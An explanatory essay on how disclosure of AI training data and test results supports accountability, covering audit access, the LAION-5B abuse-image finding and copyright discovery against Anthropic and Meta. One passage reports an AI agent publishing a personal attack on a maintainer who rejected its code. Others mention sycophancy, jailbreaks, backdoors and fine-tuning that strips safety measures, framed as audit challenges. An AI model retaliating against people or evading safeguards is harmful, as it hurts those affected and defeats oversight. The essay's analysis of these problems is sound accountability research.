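# Transparency and Recordkeeping of AI Training Data and Performance as a Basis for Accountability

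## What accountability requires and where disclosure and records come in

AI accountability is the practice of making organisations that build or use artificial intelligence answer for what they did to a court, a regulator, a customer or the public. Holding them to account requires facts, and with modern AI one company holds most of the facts. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gets its abilities from training, in which software adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model can predict a huge body of text. Users see the model's answers, but not which books and websites were in that text, how the model scored on its developer's tests, or what changed between last month's version and this month's.

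People who want to close that gap usually ask for disclosure and recordkeeping. Disclosure means that the developer, the organisation that trained the model, gives information to an outsider such as the public, a regulator, a customer or an auditor. Recordkeeping means that the developer records information about an event when it happens and keeps it, even if no outsider ever sees it. The European Union and California now require developers to describe their training data publicly. Defenders of these laws often argue that accountability is impossible without transparency. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what accountability means.

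### The parts of accountability

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, traces it to 1085, when William I of England required property holders to give a count of what they owned. Now the authorities owe citizens an account. The word has also grown so vague that Bovens compares it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions".

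Bovens defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, has a duty to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a minister, parliament, court, audit office or journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

A developer that posts a long document about its new model on its website has informed people, but for Bovens this is "non-committal provision of information", which falls short of accountability. The document may be excellent, but nobody had a right to it, no particular body has the job of reading it, a reader with a follow-up question may get no reply, and the developer would face no consequences if the document were thin. *Two Concepts of Accountability*, a later paper by Bovens, separates accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. A company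 that publishes generously but remains free to stop can have the virtue without the mechanism.

Scholars disagree about what consequences accountability requires. Bovens requires only the possibility of consequences, and counts informal ones such as bad publicity, because an ombudsman with no power to punish can still get people redress. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, argues that there is no accountability without sanctions. Kun also adds a last step, changing the AI system itself, on the ground that accountability is meant to improve future conduct. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, analysed 27 interviews with engineers, lawyers and researchers who work on AI, and concluded that enforcing consequences is the critical bottleneck in AI accountability. The interviewees came through LinkedIn and personal contacts, so this is tentative evidence.

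Bovens wrote about the institutions of the European Union, whose officials normally have a formal duty to report to somebody. A private AI company has no such duty until a law or a contract creates one. The forum also needs a standard to judge by. Bovens leaves this standard mostly implicit, but *LAAF* (2026), a framework for software built on language models, includes it as a separate element.

### From credit scores to algorithms

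Lawmakers faced a version of this problem half a century ago. Credit scoring, which uses a statistical formula to turn a loan application into a number, began in the late 1950s. By the end of the 1970s, most of the largest American lenders used it, according to the Federal Reserve. In 1973, an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare warned that computers were making it easier for record systems to affect people than for people to affect record systems. The first principle in its report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, was that no system of personal records should exist in secret. Other principles would have let people find out what their records contained and correct them.

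A 1976 bill, summarised in a White House file at the Ford Presidential Library (1976), then required creditors to give specific reasons for a refusal if the applicant asked. Fair Isaac, the best-known maker of credit scores, objected that the only accurate reason was that the applicant's score had fallen below the line. In *Keeping Score on Credit Scores*, her testimony to a congressional subcommittee, Fortney (2010) recalled that neither Congress nor the Federal Reserve's staff accepted this. Lenders had to identify the four principal factors that had kept the applicant below the necessary score. Under Regulation B, which implements the credit law, merely stating that an applicant missed the qualifying score is "insufficient". A sample letter from the CFPB, the US regulator for consumer finance, lists reasons such as too few bank references, type of occupation and the number of recent inquiries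 on the applicant's credit report.

That letter explains a single decision. The applicant can use it to correct a mistake or try another lender, but she cannot learn from it whether the lender refuses women more often than men, because that depends on thousands of decisions. Finding that out requires an audit, which is an examination against a stated standard by someone other than the system's maker. Federal Reserve examiners check whether banks' scoring models comply with the law and take enforcement action when they find violations, as the Federal Reserve (2010) told Congress. An audit depends on records of the criteria the lender applied. Fortney, who ran the credit division of the Federal Trade Commission in the 1980s, said that scoring had greatly helped enforcement there because officials could evaluate the actual criteria instead of guessing at a loan officer's judgement. By 2010 she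 was a lawyer for the credit industry and generally admired scoring, but this observation comes from her time in government. The letter to the applicant and the file for the examiner are both disclosures, but neither makes the lender's formula public.

In the same body of law, the standard for judging lenders can change while disclosure requirements stay the same. In April 2026 the CFPB ended liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for "disparate impact", where criteria that look neutral disadvantage one group more than others. None of the three main changes that the law firm Steptoe describes in *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* affects the letter of reasons. Courts therefore have fewer grounds for finding a lender liable, even if it discloses exactly as much as before.

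Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, extended the question from credit to computing in a 1996 paper, *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. She described four barriers to accountability: so many people contribute to a system that no one person seems answerable ("many hands"), developers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and software companies own their products while disclaiming liability for them.

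A standard case in this literature is the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine whose faults injured and killed patients in the 1980s. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* recounts that the manufacturer had great difficulty reproducing the conditions under which clinics had seen the problems, and that the US Food and Drug Administration later restructured its reporting requirements for radiation equipment. When a fault is hard to reproduce, a record from the moment it happened may be the best evidence available. Records would also help with the problem of many hands, where responsibility is spread across many people, but they would do very little about a licence that disclaims liability.

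Research on "algorithmic accountability" developed over the following decades and adopted much of Bovens's scheme. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues combined that scheme with Nissenbaum's four barriers and applied both to machine learning. They argue that one has to settle, for any given system, who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. They regard transparency as necessary for working out who was responsible for a harm and where it came from.

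### How developers build a model, and where the facts arise

"Where it came from" can mean many places. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, outlines the usual stages of AI development. These stages overlap in practice, and different companies sometimes carry out different ones.

Developers and data workers gather training material from across the internet. They remove duplicates and harmful content, and may also remove private or copyrighted items. Each item has a provenance, meaning where it came from, who made it, and on what terms the developer obtained it. Each filter is a decision about what to exclude from the training data. Provenance and filtering decisions are fairly easy to record at the time, but much harder to recover two years later, when websites have changed and the discarded files are gone.

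In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Someone may later need to know exactly which version of the dataset was used, and in what proportions its contents were mixed. The finished parameters are a poor substitute for a record of this because they reflect the data's effects but don't list what it contained.

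During fine-tuning, developers train the model further on worked examples, reward outputs that human raters prefer, or reward answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. Some of the training data is synthetic, meaning that software generated it. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, which may be another company's product. The training data therefore includes far more than the material first collected from the internet, and a full account of it should include the instructions to raters and the name of any teacher model.

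Developers test models throughout development, typically alternating between fine-tuning and testing until the results meet their specification. A published score may therefore be the last of a series, and a reader who sees only that score cannot tell how many attempts came before it or which tests the developer dropped.

**Release.** The developer combines the model with other parts, such as a chat interface, web access and a filter for harmful content, to make a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains several models, including GPT-5. Release can mean a public download or online access. Outsiders know least about systems that a company uses only internally. After release, a deployer, an organisation that uses the system in its own work, may add data and settings that the developer never sees.

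Developers keep changing AI systems after release, often under the same product name. A person who complains in December about an answer from May needs to know which version was running in May. An event log, an automatic and time-stamped record of what the system did, may be the only way to find out.

Some developers are very open about these stages. But according to the same survey, the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop, safeguard, evaluate and deploy most of the advanced models. The survey acknowledges that trade secrets sometimes justify withholding this information.

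### The precondition argument

The case for treating transparency as a precondition of accountability runs roughly like this:

1. A forum cannot judge a developer's conduct without evidence of what the developer did and how its system performs.
2. Much of that evidence, above all about training data and internal tests, lies with the developer.
3. Outsiders cannot reconstruct enough of it by using the product.
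4. So the forum gets the evidence only if the developer discloses it or someone inspects the developer's records.
5. Accountability includes judgement. Without disclosure or inspection, then, there is no accountability for these matters.

The first premise is nearly part of the definition of accountability. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes Olsen (2015), for whom accountability "involves establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility". One exception is a law that makes a company pay for harm regardless of fault, which Nguyen and colleagues suggest for situations where ordinary accountability is out of reach. The court would still need to know that the system caused the harm, but it could ignore how carefully the developer had filtered its data. Such a law provides compensation but very little explanation, which is perhaps only half of what Bovens means by accountability.

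Premise 3 is an empirical claim. Testing from outside reveals some facts and misses others, and the argument would fail if such testing revealed nearly everything.

The fourth step raises the question of why the developer would disclose anything. Kun argues that an actor can be sanctioned for refusing to answer as well as for bad conduct, and that this threat is what makes the actor take part. The forum needs evidence before it can judge, and if Kun is right, it may need some power over the developer to get that evidence.

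Even if every step of the argument holds, it shows only that accountability requires some competent outside forum to have access to the evidence. It does not establish the stronger claim that public disclosure is necessary. Bank examiners, for example, see scoring models that newspapers do not. The Federal Reserve's account of its own examinations shows that this arrangement exists, but not how well it works. Nguyen and colleagues reach a similar view of AI, finding that commercial secrecy obstructs public scrutiny but that forums with disclosure powers can still act.

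The strong claim follows from the weak one only with a further premise. That premise might be that the outsider with access lacks the staff or the will to use it, or that only the injured person is likely to start proceedings. A photographer cannot sue over a picture she does not know a developer used, and a regulator may never investigate on her behalf. The strong claim is most plausible in cases like hers. Both claims presuppose records, because if nobody noted where a dataset came from, an inspector with full access may learn no more than the public does.

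Disclosure is necessary for accountability but not sufficient. Bovens calls open government and freedom of information "very important prerequisites" for accountability but says they do not amount to it, since perhaps no particular forum will examine what is disclosed. A more drastic failure occurred in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little supervision). After a volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected its contribution, an OpenClaw agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. OpenClaw's code and documentation were public, though the workings of the language model inside such an agent can remain opaque. The person operating the agent could not be identified for more than a week, so there was nobody to question during that time. Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of their 20 conditions of unaccountability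 in this case, but acknowledge that choosing such an autonomous system may have raised the number.

### Who wants the information

Bovens describes the problem of "many eyes", in which an organisation is accountable to several forums at once, and each wants different information and applies different criteria. AI developers have a severe form of this problem.

Users and deployers mostly want to know how well a system performs on tasks like theirs, in their language, so that they can choose a product and know when not to rely on it. People affected by a system may never have used it. A rejected borrower or job applicant wants to know how the decision was made and whether there are grounds for a discrimination case. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) contrasts the interests of those affected with those of the organisations that provide and use AI. The organisations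 want to meet their transparency duties without harming their private interests, while the people affected expect transparency rigorous enough to let them exercise their rights.

Authors, photographers, publishers and other rights holders want to know whether their work is in the training data and how the developer obtained it, so that they can object, negotiate a licence or sue. A general description of the data may be close to useless to them, because they need to know about particular works. Researchers want enough detail to repeat tests and study how data shapes a model's behaviour. Regulators need evidence of compliance with specific rules, and unlike the others, they may have the power to demand it and the means to keep it confidential. Cooper and colleagues would add lawyers, journalists and advocacy groups, who often act for people who cannot ask for themselves.

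Competitors also want this information. A full account of what data a developer used, and in what proportions, reveals part of how its product is made, and publishing it gives rivals the same access as researchers. Kun notes that disclosure can also conflict with safety and privacy. Limiting access to a regulator or an auditor eases these conflicts, but users, rights holders and affected people must then rely on someone else to ask their questions.

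## What an auditor cannot learn from outside

The precondition argument rests on the assumption that outsiders cannot learn enough about an AI system by using it. How true this is depends on what a tester wants to know and what the developer lets her examine.

### Kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. Black-box access, which anyone with a chatbot account has, lets an auditor only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's parameters and activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing an input) and train it further. Grey-box access provides part of what white-box access does. Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, such as training data, source code, documents and internal test results, as well as help from the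 developer's staff.

| Access | What the auditor can do | A question it can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Does the system make more mistakes in Polish than in English? |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next word | How likely was a harmful answer that did not appear this time? |
| White-box | Examine and retrain the whole model | Can a little retraining bring back a dangerous ability? |
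| Outside-the-box | Read data, code and documents, and question staff | Where did the data come from, and did the developer know of the fault before release? |

Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to pander to its users. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers when a user mentions being conservative or liberal. With black-box access, she can write many conversations and compare the replies, but finding no difference tells her only about the conversations she wrote. With white-box access, she can also train a classifier, a small program that predicts the user's politics from the model's activations. If every classifier she trains fails, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander. This is stronger evidence than the black-box result, although methods for reading a model's internals are still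 imperfect and a better classifier might succeed.

An auditor who can only chat with a large language model can see it refuse dangerous requests but cannot tell how easily someone could remove those refusals. Retraining the model can reveal this. Several research groups have almost entirely undone the safety measures in such models by fine-tuning them on a small number of harmful examples.

White-box access to a model does not include records of how it was trained. Meta publicly released the parameters of its Llama 2 model, yet writers who sued the company over its Llama models still needed a court's help to find out which books Meta had used for training. Conversely, an auditor who has full documentation but no access to the model cannot check whether it behaves as described.

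Casper and colleagues reported in early 2024 that the outside audits developers had volunteered for were mostly black-box, with limited documentation. Companies had reason to prefer this because deeper access risks leaking trade secrets. Lobbying the European Union in 2021, Google also argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google was partly right, since a language model's behaviour comes mostly from its parameters and the code alone reveals little about it, but that is a reason to examine the parameters and the data as well.

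### Why testing from outside falls short

An auditor cannot test every possible input to a language model. These models read text in pieces, each a word or part of a word. With a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces, there are about 10^47 possible messages ten pieces long. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and their results partly reflect those guesses. Casper and colleagues report that black-box methods are unreliable at finding jailbreaks (inputs that get around safety measures) and backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on different behaviour). Some of the most effective attacks look like gibberish that a human tester would be very unlikely to type. Testing can prove that a fault exists, but no finite set of queries can rule out all faults without further assumptions about the system.

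Outputs also vary between runs. A chatbot usually picks each piece of its answer partly at random, so the same question can get a harmless reply one time and a harmful one the next. Suppose a question produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 runs. An auditor who asks it 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, she would need to ask roughly 3,000 times. If a million users each ask the question once, about 1,000 of them will get the harmful answer.

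Developers can change a product without announcing it, so the auditor may not be testing the same system throughout. If a fault that appeared in March is missing in June, she cannot easily tell whether the developer fixed it, a new version hides it, or her sample happened to miss it. A developer that knows her test questions can also correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw.

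An auditor who opens an account also accepts the developer's terms of use, which can forbid reverse engineering or the automated querying that a test with thousands of runs requires. The developer can close her account if she breaks them. Even if the developer never enforced these terms against researchers, they would give a cautious university a reason not to start an audit, and any audit would depend on the goodwill of the company it examines.

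An auditor can reproduce a fault reliably without learning its cause. If a hiring tool scores women lower than equally qualified men, the source might be the training data, the people who rated the model's answers, a filter or the employer's own settings. An auditor with black-box access cannot test these parts separately. She can change one detail of an application at a time and watch the score, but Casper and colleagues report that such methods often misidentify causes. Asking a language model to explain its decision is no better, because these explanations tend not to match how the model reached the decision. The cause determines whether the developer, a data supplier or the employer should answer for the harm.

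Black-box audits have nevertheless found serious faults without access to a program's parameters or training data. In *Gender Shades* (2018), the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of the darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men.

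*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Testers can easily query an AI system many times, the method works regardless of the system's internals, and the results come from the system itself, which a document may misdescribe. The outputs matter most to someone who wants to know whether a system treats people like her worse. Casper and colleagues would reply that a system can pass simple tests for discrimination and still have biases in its underlying reasoning. Both points seem right, so failing a black-box test is much stronger evidence that a system is biased than passing one is that it isn't.

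### LAION-5B

Questions about training data are harder to answer from outside, and the best-known discovery in this area came from a dataset that anyone could inspect. The nonprofit LAION published LAION-5B, a dataset of more than five billion links to images on the open web, each paired with text. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, funded its development, according to 404 Media, and parts of the dataset were used to train the generator.

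In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, which reports the results of a search for child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B. The researchers combined four methods and did not look at the material themselves. Two of the methods used hashes, short fingerprints that software computes from an image, and checked them against child-protection organisations' databases of hashes of known abuse images. A cryptographic hash matches only an identical file, whereas a perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, can also match a resized copy.

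Hash matching finds only images that somebody has already reported. To find others, Thiel used nearest-neighbour searches, which look for images with similar numerical descriptions, and classifiers, which estimate whether an image belongs to a given category. Outside organisations then checked the candidates, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

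Thiel found many hundreds of known abuse images and many new candidates that outside parties verified. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) reported more than 1,000 in total and noted that the researchers had checked only a subset of the files, so the true number was probably higher. A thousand images in five billion is one in five million, so somebody browsing the dataset at random would almost certainly have missed them. The search succeeded because software could compare files with a list.

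The researchers reported the images' web addresses to child-protection organisations in the United States and Canada so that the material could be removed, and LAION quickly took its datasets offline. 404 Media also found public chats in which LAION's leaders had discussed the risk of collecting such images as early as 2021. Fortune (2023) reported that Thiel called for anyone who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete them or have them cleaned, and for platforms to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion. The dataset's openness made the clean-up harder, because many people already had copies of the list and no central authority hosted the images.

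The finding showed that the images were in the dataset, but not how much they contributed to any generator's ability to produce abusive pictures. It also doesn't show whether LAION was more careless than companies that collected images from the same web and published no list. LAION may have got the bad publicity because its dataset was the one people could check.

Outsiders could not repeat the check on an undisclosed dataset. Hash matching needs the image or its address, and a finished model cannot be searched for either. Prompting the model is a poor substitute. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that a model can memorise an item without ever reproducing it, so a lack of abusive outputs is weak evidence that the dataset contained no abusive images. An abusive output would not prove that it did, because the model may have combined elements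 of separate, lawful pictures.

Membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given item was in the training data, helps only if the auditor already has the item. Shen and colleagues therefore distinguish whether the data a developer lists really went into the model from whether the list is complete. Completeness is very hard to verify when the auditor doesn't know what to test for. Some facts leave no trace in a model's behaviour, so an auditor cannot learn by querying the model whether people consented to the use of their data, or whether the developer accurately reported what it paid the workers who labelled the data.

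### What courts have extracted

A lawsuit can force the disclosure of some of these facts. Under American discovery rules, each side can demand documents, written answers and testimony from the other before trial, and a judge can compel a party that resists.

In August 2024 the writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, for copyright infringement. The plaintiffs served 186 document requests, and Anthropic produced more than 80,000 documents, according to the *Bartz v Anthropic Case Management Statement* (2026). The parties also agreed on a protocol for inspecting training data and source code.

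The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), by Judge William Alsup, describes how Anthropic acquired pirated books. In early 2021 an Anthropic co-founder downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from the pirate library LibGen, and in July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from another, the Pirate Library Mirror. To explain why Anthropic had not bought the books, Alsup quoted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on avoiding "legal/practice/business slog".

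It is hard to see how talking to Claude could have revealed where Anthropic got the books. Software filtered what went into the model and what came out, and the authors who sued did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy of their work. Judge Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, meaning copyright law allowed it without permission, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Anthropic's legal exposure therefore came from how it had obtained the books. On questions of provenance, at least, the claim that outsiders cannot learn enough from the product looks very strong.

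Anthropic had downloaded catalogues for LibGen and PiLiMi with titles, authors and ISBNs, so the court could list, for example, five copies of Bartz's novel *The Herd*. The company was less forthcoming about what it had done with the books. It produced a spreadsheet showing the composition of various training mixes, then clawed it back, and it maintained that it could not count all its copying. Alsup held such gaps against Anthropic. Kun regards a penalty for refusing to answer as part of accountability, and this was a modest version of one.

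Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the same court approved the deal in July 2026 in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The authors' lawyers expected the settlement to cover about 500,000 works, according to Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025). In the agreement, Anthropic certified that it had used no LibGen or PiLiMi material in any commercial model, although Alsup had found that it trained some models on parts of those collections. The certification and the finding can both be true if Anthropic never sold those models, but a Claude user has no practical way to check.

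Discovery is a slow and narrow way to learn such things. The facts in Alsup's order were three to four years old by the time he published them. A plaintiff needs a legal claim and some reason to suspect the defendant, and much of what she receives stays confidential. She also gets only what she thinks to request. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by authors over the Llama models, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson refused to order Meta to hand over the training data for Llama 4 and 5 because the plaintiffs' requests had named only the first three versions. He also refused to order Meta to hand over its download logs, because none of the requests the plaintiffs relied on covered them.

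The same ruling, *Public Version of Discovery Order at ECF No. 366* (2025), shows how little a formal answer can reveal. Asked to admit that it had used the authors' books, Meta admitted to using "some text from" them, which could have meant a sentence or a whole novel. Meta argued that answering precisely would require a hugely burdensome word-by-word comparison. Hixson called the responses "hopelessly vague" and ordered Meta to indicate roughly how much of each book it had used. Meta also said that Books3 was the only one of its training datasets for which it knew of a list of works.

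Missing lists may help to explain a later dispute about magazines. At a hearing in September 2026, copyright plaintiffs pointed out that Meta had disclosed only nine magazine issues, from across 17 years, as training material. The judge told Meta's lawyer that the likelihood of Meta having used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. The judge's doubt is not a finding that Meta hid anything. Meta may have honestly counted the issues it could identify, but that count would then be a poor guide to how many it used.

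Entrepreneur Media, a magazine and book publisher that is also suing Meta in California, had described this problem in May. In Entrepreneur Media and Meta's *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), the publisher reported that its expert had found 16 more of its works in a single dataset, one of the few with searchable metadata. It said that the other datasets lacked the bibliographic information needed to identify individual works. By then Meta had handed over terabytes of data and was still investigating whether it could identify Entrepreneur's works in its own training datasets. If Meta cannot, more disclosure will not help the publisher much, because nobody made the record it needs to identify its works.

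In October 2026 Magistrate Judge Hixson ordered Meta to name everyone who had approved downloading pirated collections that contained Entrepreneur's works. For three related suits, he also ordered the company to explain how it had acquired nine terabytes of pirate-library data that it deleted in July 2023 (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen*, 2026). Unless a copy survives, the plaintiffs cannot examine those files, and Meta will have to base its explanation on whatever logs, messages and memories remain.

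## What developers can disclose about training data

Meta may be unable to find one publisher's works in its own datasets because nobody recorded which works went in. In 2018, well before the lawsuits, three groups of researchers published standard forms for describing a dataset as a remedy for this problem. Shen and colleagues trace the current legal requirements in California and the European Union partly to that kind of work.

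### Datasheets, data statements and nutrition labels

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes documenting datasets as the electronics industry documents components, each of which comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. A dataset's creators would answer dozens of questions, from why they made it to how they will maintain it. They would say whether the dataset is a sample of something larger and, if so, how representative it is, as well as who collected the data and how much they were paid. They would also disclose whether the people in the data consented to its use and can withdraw that consent, whether the raw data was kept along with the cleaned version, and which tasks, if any, the dataset should never be used for.

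Gebru and colleagues tested their datasheet questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these were grouped in one section, so the researchers spread them through the form. After lawyers reviewed the draft, the researchers stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and instead asked for facts that would help readers judge compliance. They acknowledge that a datasheet takes time to write and can create legal risks, including the accidental release of proprietary information. A datasheet also does not prove what a dataset contains, because it is the creators' own account.

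*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) presents a form for documenting collections of text and speech. The form covers the language variety, the speakers or writers, and the annotators who label the data. Researchers were leaving out basic facts at the time. Surveys of two conferences found that 33% to 81% of papers did not name the language they studied, which always appeared to be English. The form begins with a "curation rationale", in which the dataset's creators explain which texts they included and their goals in selecting them.

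In *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (2018), Holland, Hosny and colleagues designed a label for datasets, modelled on the labels on food. It has seven modules, ranging from basic facts such as size and licence to charts of how one column of a table relates to another. They rated each module by how much manual effort it takes and how much of the underlying data it exposes. Software can draw the charts with little effort, and they expose much more than a written account of where the data came from, which takes a lot of effort. The prototype handled only tables with fewer than 10,000 rows, which is tiny compared with the text used to train a language model. The team's later redesign, described in *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (2022), shows readers information relevant to their intended use.

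Researchers have cited the papers that introduced datasheets and model cards (a similar form for a finished model) more than 2,000 times each, according to *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025). But the largest developers became more secretive about training data to gain a competitive advantage and avoid liability, according to *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press.

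### The audit of dataset licences

A datasheet describes one dataset, but a developer may train a model on hundreds, many of which repackage older ones. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023) investigated how well licence information survives this repackaging. They took 44 popular collections of fine-tuning data, containing 1,858 text datasets, and searched papers, code repositories and hosting sites for the terms each dataset's creators set. They then compared these terms with the licences listed on three websites where developers find data.

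GitHub listed no licence for 72% of the datasets, Papers with Code for 70% and Hugging Face for 69%. After the researchers searched for the missing licences, about 31% of the datasets still had none. They judged the listed terms too permissive in 29% of cases on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code. Contributors had often assumed that the licence on a project's code also covered its data.

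The rates for permissive errors include restricted datasets for which a site listed no licence. By the researchers' counts, Hugging Face listed 122 datasets, about 7% of the total, as available for commercial use when their terms limited them to non-commercial or academic use. Such wrong listings are less common than the headline rate suggests, but they are probably more dangerous than missing ones, because a cautious developer can avoid a dataset with no licence but has no warning that a listed licence is wrong. Some of the restrictions are also open to dispute. OpenAI's terms of use forbid using its models' outputs to build competing models. The researchers counted these terms as a non-commercial licence, although they may not bind people who obtained the outputs from someone else.

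Few developers will write datasheets by hand for hundreds of sources. Longpre and colleagues therefore built software that compiles a "Data Provenance Card", which is similar to a bibliography and lists each dataset's creators, sources and licence. Gebru and colleagues had opposed automating datasheets because they wanted the questions to make creators think about what they were doing. Automation seems unavoidable at this scale, but software can compile only what somebody wrote down. Volunteers had to go through about 500 academic papers to recover the original sources of these datasets.

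### From a description to the data itself

Shen and colleagues sort the possible disclosures into two levels, each with subdivisions. At level 1 a developer describes its data, and at level 2 it gives some access to the data. To see how useful these disclosures are, suppose an illustrator suspects that a company trained its image generator on one of her pictures.

The least revealing disclosure is **dataset information** (level 1a). The developer states roughly how much data it used, the kinds of sources it drew on, how it cleaned the data, and whether the data includes copyrighted, personal or synthetic material. This takes little work if the developer kept decent records, and it gives competitors almost nothing. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes a description by Google that lists public datasets, data from web crawlers, commercially licensed data and data from users of Google's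 products. A customer who objects to training on user data could act on that description. The illustrator would learn only that the company had collected material from the web, which she had probably assumed.

With **supply-chain information** (level 1b), the developer explains how, when and from whom it obtained the data. This can include licences, contracts with suppliers, whether people consented, and how much the annotators earned. Such information is more sensitive because it can reveal business relationships and give rights holders grounds to sue. If the developer discloses that it crawled the website hosting the illustrator's portfolio after she posted the picture, she has good reason to suspect that the picture was used. But the crawler may have missed that page, or a filter may have removed the picture. Hugging Face's *Policy Questions Blog 1* recommends roughly this level of detail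 as a minimum standard, but acknowledges that it would not be enough for full accountability. Under that standard, developers would say which sources went into which dataset.

With **membership access** (level 2a), she can finally submit the picture and learn from the developer whether it is in the training data. The developer can keep the dataset private but needs a searchable index of it. Shen and colleagues warn that such a service is costly and could reveal how the company builds its products. For instance, a competitor might submit a million pictures and work out from the answers which sites the company had crawled.

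The answer also depends on what counts as a match. If the company shrank the illustrator's picture before training, a search for identical files will miss it. A perceptual hash would probably find the smaller copy, but might miss a heavily cropped one or a photograph of a printed poster. Similarly, a search for identical strings of words misses paraphrases and translations, and Shen and colleagues cite research in which language models reproduced text even though the training data contained none of its original word sequences. A developer that defines a match narrowly can therefore truthfully answer "no" after training on something very similar. The search must also cover the data used to train the model, including any that the developer has since deleted. An outsider cannot confirm any of this without access to the data.

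**Subset access** (level 2b) gives outsiders part of the data, such as a sample or the portion that was already public. This reveals more than a membership search but would help the illustrator less. If the company released one picture in every thousand at random, hers would have a 0.1% chance of being included. A random sample would be much more useful to an auditor who wants to know how often older people appear in the pictures. With 10,000 pictures, the auditor could usually estimate their share to within about one percentage point, however many billions of pictures the dataset held. She would have to trust the company to choose the sample at random, because it could easily pick one that made the dataset look better.

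Under **full access** (level 2c), the developer releases all the training data. The illustrator, or someone with the computing power to help her, can then search for the picture using any definition of a match. The risks are also highest at this level, because the data may contain trade secrets, personal details and other people's copyrighted work. LAION published only links to images, but this still left lists of abuse images in circulation. Links also stop working as websites change, so a later reader may be unable to see what the model learned from.

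Even full access to the training data would not reveal most information about its supply chain. An illustrator could find her picture in the files without learning who had supplied it or whether the supplier claimed to have permission. A labour-rights group could not learn from the files what the annotators earned.

### The specification gap

Shen and colleagues match each aim of data transparency with the least disclosure that would serve it. The table restates their main pairings as plain questions.

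| Aim | Question | Least disclosure needed |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Does the training data contain personal information, and how did the developer collect it? | Dataset and supply-chain information |
| Privacy | Are my name and likeness in it? | Membership access |
| Data quality | Did the developer use varied sources and clean the data? | Dataset and supply-chain information |
| Data quality | Does the data represent the people it should? | Subset or full access |
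| Copyright | Did the developer obtain licences? | Supply-chain information |
| Copyright | Is my work in the data? | Membership access |
| Valid evaluation | Did the developer remove test questions from the training data? | Dataset information |
| Valid evaluation | Is this particular test question in it? | Membership access |
| Labour conditions | Did workers receive fair pay, and was there forced or child labour? | Supply-chain information |

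The questions about evaluation matter because a model trained on a test can score well without having the ability the test measures, a problem called contamination.

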